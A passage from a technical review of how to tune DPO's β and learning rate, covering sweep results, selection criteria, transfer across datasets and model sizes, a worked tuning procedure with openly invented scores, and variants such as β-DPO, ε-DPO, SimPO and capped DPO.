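At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings differed by about 295 points on the Elo scale, which converts rating gaps into expected win rates. At that gap, the better model should win 84.5% of comparisons. DPO's gain over the SFT model was 176 points, or a win rate of 73.3%. If that gain belongs to the best setting, the worst setting made the model about 119 points worse than the SFT model, which it should beat only a third of the time.

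These 295 points reflect the combined effect of β and the learning rate, each of which varied eightfold across the grid. The developer of a real model would have to choose both.

Mahadik and colleagues combined benchmarks with different scales by standardising each benchmark's scores across the settings for a given model, then averaging the results. The table shows each model's best setting under three such averages, with the learning rate first and β second.

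| Model | All eleven benchmarks | Chat benchmarks | Fixed-answer benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 8 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 |
| 1.7B | 8 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.02 | 8 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
| 4B | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
| 8B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 |
| 14B | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.02 |

On all eleven benchmarks together, the best learning rate fell twentyfold between the 1.7B and the 14B model, while the best β stayed at 0.01. But 0.01 was the lowest value in the grid, so a smaller β might have done better, or might have led to the sort of collapse that Liu and colleagues saw. In some cases, no other β was tried at the same learning rate, as with 4 × 10⁻⁷ for the 4B model. The evidence that a low β suited this dataset is stronger among the nine shared settings, where every combination was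 tested and 0.01 came first for all five models.

Each setting had a single training seed, so it is unknown how often a second run would change which setting scored best. A gap of 295 Elo points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the ranking of neighbouring settings in the grid could easily be.

### Which scores should decide

Validation loss is the obvious criterion, as it costs almost nothing to compute. Mahadik and colleagues measured how much a developer would lose by relying on it, using a quantity they call regret:

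$$\text{regret}=\frac{\text{best score}-\text{score of the chosen setting}}{\text{best score}-\text{worst score}}$$

Regret is 0 for the best setting and 1 for the worst. Picking the setting with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.53 across all benchmarks and 0.62 on the chat benchmarks. A random pick would average 0.5 if scores were spread evenly between best and worst. For the 0.6B model, the setting with the lowest loss had the worst chat score.

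DPO losses at different β are not on the same scale, but even among runs with the same β, loss still did not reliably predict benchmark scores. The rank correlation between low loss and high benchmark scores (1 if the two rankings agree perfectly, −1 if one reverses the other) ranged from −0.67 for the 0.6B model to 0.67 for the 14B model. Accuracy on the training pairs, which also appears in most training logs, ranked learning rates almost perfectly for the two smallest models but was not useful for the three larger ones.

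One result supports using validation loss to choose settings. In preliminary runs, Mahadik and colleagues used a search algorithm to pick 20 settings per model, aiming to minimise this loss. The setting with the lowest loss had an average regret of 0.16 on the fixed-answer benchmarks but 0.39 on chat. These regrets are not comparable with those from the main grid, because the preliminary runs started from SFT models trained with a different loss and covered much higher learning rates. Low validation loss may be a passable guide for a developer who cares only about fixed-answer tests, but the main grid does not support this.

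Downstream benchmarks are better, but the best setting varies between them. Rankings of the settings were fairly consistent across the four chat benchmarks, with average correlations between 0.47 and 0.84 depending on the model. Among the fixed-answer benchmarks, the average correlation was only between −0.10 and 0.27. These benchmarks measure different abilities, so a setting that is best for mathematics may be poor for common sense. For the three larger models, the best learning rates for the chat benchmarks were also five to ten times lower than those for the fixed-answer benchmarks. A developer has to decide which type of benchmark matters more before looking at the results.

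Chat benchmarks might agree only because they reflect one judge's preferences. To check, Mahadik and colleagues had two language models from different developers, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B, score the same answers. The judges' overall chat rankings correlated at 0.90 or higher for every model of 1.7B or larger. For the 0.6B model the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because the settings produced answers too similar to tell apart. The two judges could still share a bias, such as favoring long answers, which their agreement would not reveal.

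### Carrying a setting to another dataset or model

Developers often copy β and the learning rate from a published recipe. To see how much this hurts performance, Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine shared settings on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, starting from the same SFT models. They then checked how the best setting on each dataset had performed on the other.

| Model | Best on Dolci | Best on UltraFeedback | Regret, Dolci to UltraFeedback | Regret, UltraFeedback to Dolci |
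|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.7B | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 4B | 2 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| 8B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶, 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the 8B and 14B models, the best of the nine settings on each dataset was the worst on the other. Regret measures only where a setting fell between the best and worst, not how large the difference in quality was. Even so, this result is a strong reason to search again on a new dataset instead of copying the setting.

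The content of the pairs may not have caused the reversal. The two datasets also differ in size, so one epoch took about 2,031 steps on Dolci and 469 on UltraFeedback. The 8B and 14B models did best with a learning rate four times higher on UltraFeedback, so the product of learning rate and steps was almost the same on both datasets, at 0.0020 and 0.0019. Some of the apparent dataset effect may come from the need for enough total movement in the weights. Runs with equal numbers of steps on both datasets would settle the question. Until then, a developer who moves to a dataset a quarter of the size should include a learning rate about four times higher in the new search. The difference in the best β, 0.01 against 0.04, has no such simple explanation, and both values are at the edge of the grid.

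Tuning on a small model to save money is also risky. The best setting for the 1.7B model had a regret of 0.997 on the 4B model, while the best setting for the 0.6B model had a regret of only 0.29 on the 8B model, despite the larger difference in size. On the chat benchmarks, the rankings of the settings were similar within the two smallest models and within the three largest, but every correlation between the two groups was negative. Results from another model family were also unreliable. The rankings of the nine settings for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same data, had a correlation of −0.40.

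### Stopping poor runs early

The first part of a run on the target model is a better guide to how settings will rank than a complete run on a different model. Mahadik and colleagues saved checkpoints about every 10% of training and compared the ranking of settings at each checkpoint with the final ranking. The table gives the correlations at about 30% of training.

| Model | Dolci, all benchmarks | UltraFeedback, chat benchmarks |
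|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1.7B | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 4B | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 8B | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 14B | 0.63 | 0.65 |

For the 4B model on Dolci, the leader at this point was the eventual winner. At 20% of training, the leader was also the final winner for two of three Llama models, and had a regret of 0.145 for the third. But stopping that early can be unreliable. On UltraFeedback, the correlation for the 1.7B model was only 0.08 at 20% of training, then recovered to 0.72 at 30%.

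These correlations probably overstate somewhat how well an early score predicts the result of a new run with the same settings, because the early checkpoint and the final model come from the same run and share a random seed. The correlations also weaken as models get larger, where short runs would save the most. A developer should therefore use short runs to discard the bottom half of the candidates, and let several of the best continue.

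The early checkpoints came from runs whose learning rate was set to fall slowly over the whole epoch. A complete short run, with the learning rate falling to zero after 600 steps, is a different test. It is safer to schedule the learning rate for the full run, pause, and save the optimiser's state so that training can resume.

Software that uses earlier results to pick each new setting can help when there is enough compute. Mahadik and colleagues compared four such methods with random search in simulations built from their logged runs. With compute for about sixteen full runs, the most consistent method, conformalised quantile regression, beat random search by 0.08 to 0.16 on the standardised chat score. With compute for about two full runs, no method beat random search, because the compute ran out before earlier results could guide the search. The simulations interpolate between real runs,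 so they are better evidence about the search methods than about where the best β lies.

### Why some sweeps find that β hardly matters

Papers that propose a new training method often include a small sweep of β and report stable results. Two papers from 2026 show how these results can be consistent with the collapses described above.

*SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that gives each preference pair its own β. For baselines, it applies standard DPO to four chat models at β = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, training LoRA adapters for one epoch on UltraFeedback. *DIFFCOT* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the DPO loss to windows of mathematical reasoning steps, so that a model learns to repair earlier steps as it writes the next one. It tests β = 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 on two models.

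The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for chat and accuracy for mathematics. SVAMP contains short word problems, and MATH level 4 contains hard competition problems. "Spread" is the difference in percentage points between the scores at the best and worst β.

| Task | Model | β range | Before training | Best | Spread | Spread as a share of the best gain | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
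| Chat | Qwen3-4B | 0.1–0.5 | 4.8 | 7.5 | 2.3 | 88% | 1 |
| Chat | Gemma-3-4B | 0.1–0.5 | 39.0 | 41.1 | 0.5 | 24% | 1 |
| Chat | Mistral-7B v0.3 | 0.1–0.5 | 13.7 | 32.6 | 1.5 | 8% | 1 |
| Chat | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1–0.5 | 30.7 | 34.8 | 1.3 | 30% | 1 |
| SVAMP | Llama-3-8B | 0.05–0.2 | 72.2 | 76.9 | 2.2 | 47% | 3 for main results |
| SVAMP | Qwen3-4B | 0.05–0.2 | 86.8 | 90.2 | 3.0 | 88% | 3 for main results |
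| MATH level 4 | Llama-3-8B | 0.05–0.2 | 7.4 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 57% | 3 for main results |
| MATH level 4 | Qwen3-4B | 0.05–0.2 | 10.5 | 24.4 | 2.3 | 17% | 3 for main results |

No spread exceeds three points, and Cao and colleagues reasonably call their method stable within this range. But a spread in points is hard to interpret without knowing how much the model gained from training. For Qwen3-4B on chat, raising β from 0.1 to 0.3 removed nearly all of that gain, which can support calling the method sensitive. For Mistral-7B, the effect of the same change was trivial compared with a gain of almost 19 points.

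Many of these differences are also within the noise. A win rate of 35% on AlpacaEval 2 has a standard error of about 1.7 points, which is more than the spread for Gemma, Mistral or Llama. The mathematics tests used at most 300 problems each, so their standard errors are often around 2 points. Such sweeps can rule out very poor results within the range, but they are too noisy to identify the best β.

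The range of coefficients tested explains most of the disagreement with Liu and colleagues. They covered a factor of twenty and found the steep losses at 0.01 and below. The chat sweep covers a factor of five and the mathematics sweep a factor of four, and neither goes below 0.05, so neither tested the values where those losses occur.

Narrow sweeps also tend to centre on a setting that someone has already tuned. Cao and colleagues used β = 0.1 in their main experiments, with a separate learning rate for each model on MATH, and 0.1 came out best in all four of their comparisons. If the learning rates were chosen to work well at β = 0.1, the other values were at a disadvantage, and the comparisons would not show whether a different learning rate would have improved their results. DPO can fairly be called robust to small changes around a tuned setting, but sensitive when the search starts without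 one.

### Values in published recipes

Published values of β differ by a factor of 500, but much of the difference comes from whether a recipe's loss is length-normalised.

| Source of the value | What β multiplies | β | Equivalent in standard DPO for 500-token responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr and Tulu 2 (2023) | Sum over tokens | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tulu 3 (2024) and Olmo 3 (2025) | Average over tokens | 5 | 0.01 |
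| Mahadik and colleagues, best on Dolci | Sum over tokens | 0.01, the lowest tried | 0.01 |
| Cao and colleagues, mathematics | Sum over tokens | 0.1 | 0.1 |

After conversion, the value used for Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 matches the one that did best in Mahadik and colleagues' runs on Olmo 3's preference data. This is modest evidence that the low value works well for long chat responses.

He and colleagues report that open-source toolkits usually default to a β of about 0.1, with a recommended range of 0.1 to 0.5, and that some commercial fine-tuning services accept anything from 0 to 2. Liu and colleagues got their best results below that recommended range when they used the SFT model as the reference. The Dolci grid stopped at 0.08, so it didn't test values within the range, but its lowest β gave the best combined result on the eleven benchmarks for all five models. A search that starts at the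 default should therefore extend further below it than above it.

Learning rates are just as hard to copy. Mahadik and colleagues' best values were between 4 × 10⁻⁷ and 8 × 10⁻⁶, with 128 pairs per step. Cao and colleagues trained small LoRA adapters with 8 examples per step, at rates between 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. For Qwen3-4B, they used a rate ten times higher than the one that did best across all benchmarks in the Dolci grid. A published learning rate is hard to use without knowing the batch size, the number of steps, and whether training updated the whole model or an adapter.

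### A tuning procedure with numbers

Suppose a developer wants to train an 8-billion-parameter chat model on 260,000 pairs. Mahadik and colleagues report 1,578 hours of H100 GPU time for 15 such runs, or about 105 hours each, and roughly 3 hours to score one checkpoint. The scores below are invented, but the GPU times are based on those figures.

Before training, the developer decides what will count as success. Here it is the win rate against the SFT model on 1,000 prompts, averaged over two judges from different developers, provided that accuracy on a set of maths problems does not fall noticeably. The developer also tests the SFT model on these problems to get a baseline.

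The first search combines three learning rates with three values of β, each spaced by a factor of about three. Wide spacing matters more than fine detail at this stage. All nine runs follow the schedule for a full epoch but pause at 30%, for a total of about 284 GPU-hours. The win rates are:

| Learning rate | β = 0.01 | β = 0.03 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 60% | 57% | 54% |
| 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 63% | 61% | 57% |
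| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 49% | 58% | 60% |

A developer who had tried only the highest learning rate would have concluded that β should be 0.1 and that 0.01 ruins the model. At either of the lower rates, 0.01 would have looked better than 0.1. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the top few settings are close to tied, but the setting that scored 49% is clearly worse.

The leading configuration uses β = 0.01, the lowest value in the grid, so a lower value might do better. The developer tests β = 0.003 at the two lower learning rates, which takes another 63 GPU-hours. The results are 62% at 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 52% at 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. The 52% result shows that quality falls at the lower β for the leading learning rate, while the 62% result adds a new candidate. If the new candidate had been well ahead of everything else, the developer would have had to extend the grid again.

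Before training further, the developer compares how the two judges rank the eleven settings. If the rankings differ substantially, a few hundred human comparisons between the leading candidates are more useful than more training runs. Here the judges agree, so the developer continues training with the three best settings to the end of the epoch, which takes about 220 GPU-hours. The developer also measures drift on fresh responses and repeats the maths test.

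| Learning rate, β | Win rate at 30% | Win rate at the end | Change in maths accuracy | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, 0.01 | 63% | 62% | −5 points | 48 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷, 0.003 | 62% | 65% | −2 points | 40 |
| 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, 0.03 | 61% | 65% | 0 points | 22 |

The early leader has stopped improving and become worse at maths. With 1,300 problems and an accuracy around 75%, a score has a standard error of 1.2 points, so a fall of 5 points is probably real, but a fall of 2 may be noise. The developer drops this setting. Its checkpoint from 30% of the way through training could still be a fallback, since a shorter run at a low β sometimes beats a complete one, but the developer would need to test that checkpoint on maths separately.

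The two remaining candidates have equal win rates, but each has been trained only once. Pollanen's sweep showed how much a skill score can vary between seeds, so the developer trains both settings twice more with new seeds, using 420 GPU-hours. The three win rates are 65%, 61% and 66% for β = 0.003, and 65%, 64% and 63% for β = 0.03, so both average 64%. Three runs are too few to show that either setting is steadier, but nothing in the results favours the smaller β. The developer chooses 0.03 because it reaches the same quality with about half the drift and no measured loss in maths, then scores the chosen model once more on prompts not used in the search.

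The whole search uses about 987 GPU-hours of training, or 9.4 full runs, plus roughly 54 hours of scoring. Training all eleven settings to the end with three seeds each would have taken 3,465 GPU-hours. With a budget for only two or three full runs, the developer could not tune β properly. The best use of that budget would be short runs at a few widely spaced settings, including one with a low learning rate, and a comparison with the SFT model to check that DPO has helped at all.

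## Variants that adapt or replace the coefficient

Tuning β takes many runs, so researchers have proposed losses that adjust β during training, drop the reference model, or limit the margin directly. Most of these variants beat DPO in their inventors' tests, but the DPO baseline was often tuned less than the new method. Each variant also adds its own settings, as *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) notes of an earlier group of DPO modifications.

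### Letting the data set β

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) began *β-DPO* with an experiment on Anthropic's HH dialogue data. The two responses in each original pair are close in quality, and raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model from 42% to 33%. When they widened the quality gap by replacing the rejected responses with ones written by a small SFT model, a larger β raised the win rate.

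Their method therefore raises β for batches whose pairs the model already separates widely:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}}=\beta_0\left[1+\alpha\,(\bar M-M_0)\right]$$

M is the gap in implicit reward between a pair's two responses, equal to β₀ times the margin, and M̄ is its average over the batch. M₀ is a running average that moves a tenth of the way towards each new batch's M̄, and α sets how strongly β is adjusted. Before computing β, the method keeps 80% of the pairs, sampling them with weights that follow a normal curve centred on M₀, so it tends to drop pairs with unusual gaps.

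For example, suppose a batch has five pairs, with β₀ = 0.1, α = 0.6, and both M₀ and the running standard deviation starting at 1.0. A batch average of 2.0 raises M₀ to 1.1 and the standard deviation to about 1.1.

| Pair | Margin (nats) | M | Relative chance of being kept | β if set for this pair alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.064 |
| B | 8 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.082 |
| C | 12 | 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.106 |
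| D | 15 | 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.124 |
| E | 60 | 6.0 | 0.00005 | 0.394 |

The filter almost certainly drops E. The other four average 1.0, slightly below M₀, so β becomes 0.094. Without the filter, β would be 0.154.

Wu and colleagues also tried giving each pair its own β, as in the last column. When 40% of the pairs had a wide quality gap, the win rate was 29% with a fixed β, 35% with a β per batch and 17% with a β per pair. One possible reason is that the formula sets no lower limit on β. Unless the code prevents it, any pair in the example with a gap below −0.57 would get a negative β, which trains the model towards the rejected response.

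On HH, the full method raised the win rate of Pythia-2.8B from 51.5% to 57.1%. Adjusting β without the filter gave 55.2%, and filtering at a fixed β gave 53.4%. For the 410-million-parameter model, filtering alone produced most of the gain. But the DPO baseline used β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ throughout. Wu and colleagues had found in their own sweep that a small β works better on data of this kind, so some of the gain might disappear against a tuned baseline.

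### A rule that moves β the other way

Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, give each pair its own β by asking how the model's preference would respond to a slightly different coefficient. They call the method ε-DPO. Training a new model for each β would be far too expensive, so they approximate one. At each position in a response, they take the difference between the trained and reference models' token scores, and stretch it by a factor of 1 + ε to imitate a smaller β or shrink it by 1 − ε to imitate a larger one. They then compare how strongly the three models favour the chosen response over the rejected one:

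| As β rises, the preference for the chosen response | β for this pair |
|---|---|
| Weakens steadily | β/(1 + ε) |
| Strengthens steadily | β/(1 − ε) |
| Does neither | β |

The batch average becomes the starting β for the next step. With ε = 0.01, β changes by at most about 1% per step, but 470 steps in the same direction would change it a hundredfold.

For one-token responses, the test depends only on the sign of the margin. β falls if training has moved the pair in the right direction and rises if it has moved the pair in the wrong direction. For longer responses and a small ε, the test also subtracts the difference in drift along the two texts, and a longer text accumulates more drift. In one published example, about sore gums, the rule raises β even though the model already strongly favours the chosen response. That response is several times longer than the rejected one, so the rule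 may be reacting partly to length.

Lee and colleagues found that ε-DPO tends to raise β for pairs with small implicit-reward gaps, where β-DPO would lower it. A pair's influence on the model depends on the size of the DPO loss's slope, βσ(−βm), where βm is the implicit-reward gap. Raising β increases that influence when the gap is below about 1.28 and reduces it above that. ε-DPO therefore gives more weight to pairs the model barely distinguishes, while a per-pair version of β-DPO gives them less. AdamW can cancel the scaling from a constant β, but not these changes, because they differ from pair to pair.

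Yet both methods have reported gains over DPO on AlpacaEval 2. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-corrected win rate was 40.3% for DPO, 43.4% for β-DPO and 46.4% for ε-DPO. ε-DPO also scored 4 points higher than DPO on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark. But Lee and colleagues searched 12 combinations of learning rate and ε for each model, and copied DPO's scores from the paper that introduced SimPO, a rival method. That DPO baseline did use a tuned β of 0.01. The two rules change β in opposite directions on the same kind of pair, so it seems unlikely that both explanations for the gains are right.

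The same paper reports a better-matched test, in which Gemma-2-2B was trained on HH with DPO and ε-DPO at four values of β from 0.01 to 0.5. ε-DPO's best win rate was higher than DPO's. Every run used the same learning rate, so the test accounts for β but not for how β interacts with the learning rate.

### Feedback from measured KL

Chai (2026), in *Adaptive KL Control for Direct Preference Optimization in Instruction-Following LLMs*, adjusts β with two feedback loops, and calls the method DualLoop-DPO. The fast loop raises β when the model is uncertain about a batch, as measured by its entropy H:

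$$\beta_{\text{total}}=\beta_{\text{base}}\,(1+4H)$$

The slow loop changes the base value according to a running average of the KL divergence, with a target of 0.04:

$$\beta_{\text{base}}\leftarrow\beta_{\text{base}}\,\exp\left(0.01\cdot\frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{avg}}-0.04}{0.04}\right)$$

An entropy of 0.5 triples β immediately. If the divergence is twice the target, the base value rises by 1% per step, which compounds to about 3.3-fold over 120 steps. The slow loop leaves the base value unchanged when the divergence differs from the target by less than 10%, and keeps it between 0.05 and 2.

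The slow loop makes sense if a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference, as in the theory. But Chai motivates the method by saying that a high β amplifies updates and causes drift. If that were true in these runs, the slow loop would make excess drift worse. A plot of β against KL during training would show which description fits.

DualLoop-DPO's reported win rates are 87% against the untrained model and 86% against DPO with a fixed β. They come from about 300 pairs, 120 steps, one learning rate and one random seed. Of the fixed values tried (0.05, 0.1 and 0.2), 0.2 did best, so a higher one might have done better still. The results are also hard to reconcile. In the preliminary sweep, DPO at β = 0.2 beat the untrained model in 92% of comparisons according to one judge and 84% according to the other. DualLoop-DPO beat the same model about as often, so under the Bradley-Terry model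 it should win roughly half its comparisons with DPO, not 86%. The sweep used only 50 prompts, but sampling noise of about 5 points is too small to explain the difference. The judges also disagreed about how often DualLoop-DPO beat β-DPO, with one putting it at 91% and the other at 64%.

### Moving the reference model

β only has meaning relative to a reference model, and TR-DPO changes that model during training. One version replaces the reference with the current model at fixed intervals, and another repeatedly blends some of the current model's weights into it. Each replacement resets the margin to zero, so pairs that had almost stopped contributing to training start to pull on the model again.

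This weakens the constraint even though β stays the same. If every stage reached the optimum for the same rewards, each would multiply the previous model's probabilities by exp(r/β). After k stages, the model would match the one from ordinary DPO with a coefficient of β/k, so four stages at β = 0.1 would act like a single run at 0.025. Real stages stop short of their optimum, but they should still weaken the constraint.

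Lee and colleagues' experiment on HH fits this account. Both versions of TR-DPO drifted further from the original model than DPO did, and neither matched ε-DPO's win rate at the same drift. On AlpacaEval 2, TR-DPO's published scores of 42.8% and 43.5% are higher than DPO's 40.3%. Testing whether the moving reference helps would require comparing TR-DPO with DPO at a smaller β and similar drift.

### Removing the reference model

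SimPO (simple preference optimisation) rewards the model's average log-probability per token and asks the chosen response to lead by a fixed amount γ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi(y_c\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi(y_r\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

Removing the reference model saves memory and computation. But the loss no longer includes the starting model, so only the learning rate, the number of steps and the flattening of the loss limit the drift. β no longer sets the penalty for divergence. Instead, β and γ together set a target margin, because the loss keeps pushing strongly until the chosen response's log-probability leads the rejected one's by γ/β nats per token. With β = 2 and γ = 1, that is half a nat per token, or 250 nats between two responses of 500 tokens.

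ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) goes further and combines SFT and preference training in one stage:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\log\pi(y_c\mid x)-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{1-\pi(y_c\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{1-\pi(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

Here π is the length-adjusted probability of a response, the geometric mean of its token probabilities. ORPO has no reference model or β, so it appears to avoid the tuning problem.

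In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B with ORPO in its original form, and then in two stages, with SFT first and only the preference term afterwards. The two-stage version raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, about level with DPO's 23.4%. The researchers then multiplied the log-odds by a coefficient β, which the original loss in effect fixes at 1. Tuning β added another 3.5 points on a similar chat task and 7 points on Reddit summaries.

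### Replacing the KL penalty

KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio, so it charges little for a response that has become a million times more likely. χPO, which Audrey Huang, Wenhao Zhan and others proposed in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), adds a chi-squared penalty, which grows with the ratio itself. In the loss, this means replacing the log-ratio for each response with

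$$\varphi(z)=z+\log z,\qquad z=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Suppose a response's reward is 2 after subtracting the normalising constant, and β = 0.1. Under the KL penalty, the ideal model makes that response e²⁰, or about 500 million, times more likely than the reference does. Under the combined penalty, the factor z satisfies z + log z = 20, so it is only about 17. An overrated response can therefore gain much less probability under the combined penalty.

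The change allows a guarantee that the KL penalty alone is too weak to give. The trained model's shortfall in reward against any chosen competitor shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n pairs, and it depends on how well the data cover that competitor's responses rather than every response the model might drift towards. The proof assumes that the responses in the pairs were sampled from the reference model, that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the network can represent the ideal model for the new penalty, and that implicit rewards stay within known limits. Public preference datasets often break the sampling assumption because other models wrote the responses. The bound also grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Developers still have to choose a β suited to the amount of data and its coverage to reach the stated rate, although χPO in theory limits the damage from a poor choice.

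Changing the divergence can lower accuracy. When Gorbatovski and colleagues replaced DPO's log-ratio with a score derived from the forward KL, Qwen2.5-14B's average accuracy on six maths benchmarks fell from 32.8% to 28.4%. They did not test χPO.

### Capping the margin

IPO gives the margin a finite target, and a newer loss gives it a ceiling. In September 2026, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, studied wrong answers that a model gives with an average token probability of at least 95%. They blame such confident errors partly on margins that grow without limit, and propose replacing βm in the DPO loss with

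$$\min(\beta m,\,C),\qquad C=C_0\exp\left(-c\,\frac{H_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\log|V|}\right)$$

H_ref is the reference model's entropy at the first token of the response, and |V| is the vocabulary size. The ceiling C is lower on prompts where H_ref is higher. Once a pair reaches the ceiling, its gradient is zero.

Researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs for one epoch at three values of β, then asked each resulting model 22,267 factual questions. The original model made 1,615 confident errors.

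| β | Confident errors, DPO | Confident errors, capped | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1,595 | 1,593 | 47.4% | 47.6% |
| 0.10 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.2% | 47.6% |
| 0.05 | 1,701 | 1,599 | 46.8% | 47.6% |

As β fell, the number of confident errors rose by 106 with standard DPO, or half a percentage point of all questions, but barely changed with the capped version. The increase is probably not just noise, because the paper also reports 1,641 errors for what appears to be the same DPO setting at β = 0.1, only 11 more than in the table. But this is a small test on one model, far shorter than a normal DPO run.

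At β = 0.2 the two methods differ by two errors, so a developer could have got about the same benefit by raising β. The test measures factual accuracy and confidence, not helpfulness, and does not show whether the cap or the larger β interferes more with what DPO is supposed to teach. It is also unclear why the capped results are so stable, because the cap applies to βm, and halving β therefore doubles the margin it allows.

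The cap made a larger difference in a ten-epoch run at β = 0.1. After eight epochs, standard DPO reached 2,409 confident errors, compared with 1,559 for DPO with the cap. Few developers would train that long, and stopping standard DPO after one epoch would have avoided most of the difference.

### When every loss gets its own search

Gorbatovski and colleagues provide the strongest test of claims that one offline loss beats another. They trained the same SFT models on the same data with eight losses, and generally searched at least six values of β and three or four learning rates for each. The table shows the best result for each loss on three of their tasks. The last column gives the range of each loss's best β across six combinations of model and task.

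| Loss | Reddit summaries, 3B (win rate) | Arena-Hard, 8B (win rate) | Maths, 14B (accuracy) | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 91.2% | 19.0% | 32.8% | 0.003–0.1 |
| IPO | 91.4% | 19.1% | 32.3% | 0.001–0.05 |
| SimPO | 91.6% | 21.5% | 31.5% | 0.5–20 |
| ORPO with β | 90.2% | 20.9% | 32.8% | 0.001–0.7 |
| Four pointwise losses | 87.2–92.6% | 13.5–17.3% | 30.8–31.0% | 0.00001–0.5 |

Pointwise losses raise the probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one separately. On tasks of medium difficulty, they did worse than losses that compare the two responses. Among the losses that compare responses, none was consistently best. SimPO scored 2.5 points higher than DPO on Arena-Hard, where each score has a margin of error of nearly 2 points, but it scored lower than DPO on maths. In Huang and colleagues' factual test, SimPO answered 45.4% of questions correctly and DPO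 47.1%, though they tried only one SimPO setting.

DPO's best β for the 8-billion-parameter chat model was 0.003, so a paper that compares its method with DPO at the customary 0.1 may be using a poorly tuned baseline. SimPO's score on maths might also have improved with a wider search, because its best β was the highest value tried.

Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test the methods that adjust β during training, and the original tests of those methods used much narrower hyperparameter searches for DPO.

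| Method | New settings | Search given to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| β-DPO | α, averaging rate, share of pairs kept | None in the main HH test |
| ε-DPO | ε | β tuned in earlier work; on HH, four values of β and one learning rate |
| DualLoop-DPO | KL target, strength of each loop, averaging rate, dead band, limits on β | Three values of β, one learning rate |
| TR-DPO, as Lee and colleagues tested it | Update interval or blending weight | Four values of β, one learning rate |
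| Capped DPO | C₀ and c | Three values of β, one learning rate |

### Sensitivity removed and sensitivity moved

A variant removes sensitivity to β if its results stay good over a range of β where DPO's do not, without adding a setting that needs equally careful tuning. Capped DPO comes closest to this, but only for confident errors and over a fourfold range of β. In a pilot with 2,000 questions, its error rate also stayed between 6.9% and 7.15% across nine combinations of C₀ and c. The rescaled loss in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* removes only β's effect on the size of each step.

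SimPO is sensitive to the ratio γ/β instead. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' maths runs, the best ratio was 0.8 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.05 for the 14-billion one, so a ratio tuned on the smaller model would not have transferred well to the larger. TR-DPO is instead sensitive to the update schedule, and DualLoop-DPO to the KL target, which a developer can at least interpret. β-DPO still depends on β₀ and α. Its win rate peaked when α was between 0.6 and 1.0, and the best filter setting differed between model sizes. ε-DPO adds only one setting, but a larger ε made both drift and quality rise faster during training, so ε also affects when to stop training.

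None of these methods removes the need to tune the learning rate. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes an open model family, reports sweeps of learning rate, β and batch size for offline DPO, its length-normalised form and online DPO. Adding three values of one new setting to a grid of three learning rates and three values of β raises the number of runs from 9 to 27. The same 27 runs could instead test DPO at three learning rates and nine values of β, so a new variant should have to beat DPO tuned on that larger grid.

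## The KL coefficient in online reinforcement learning

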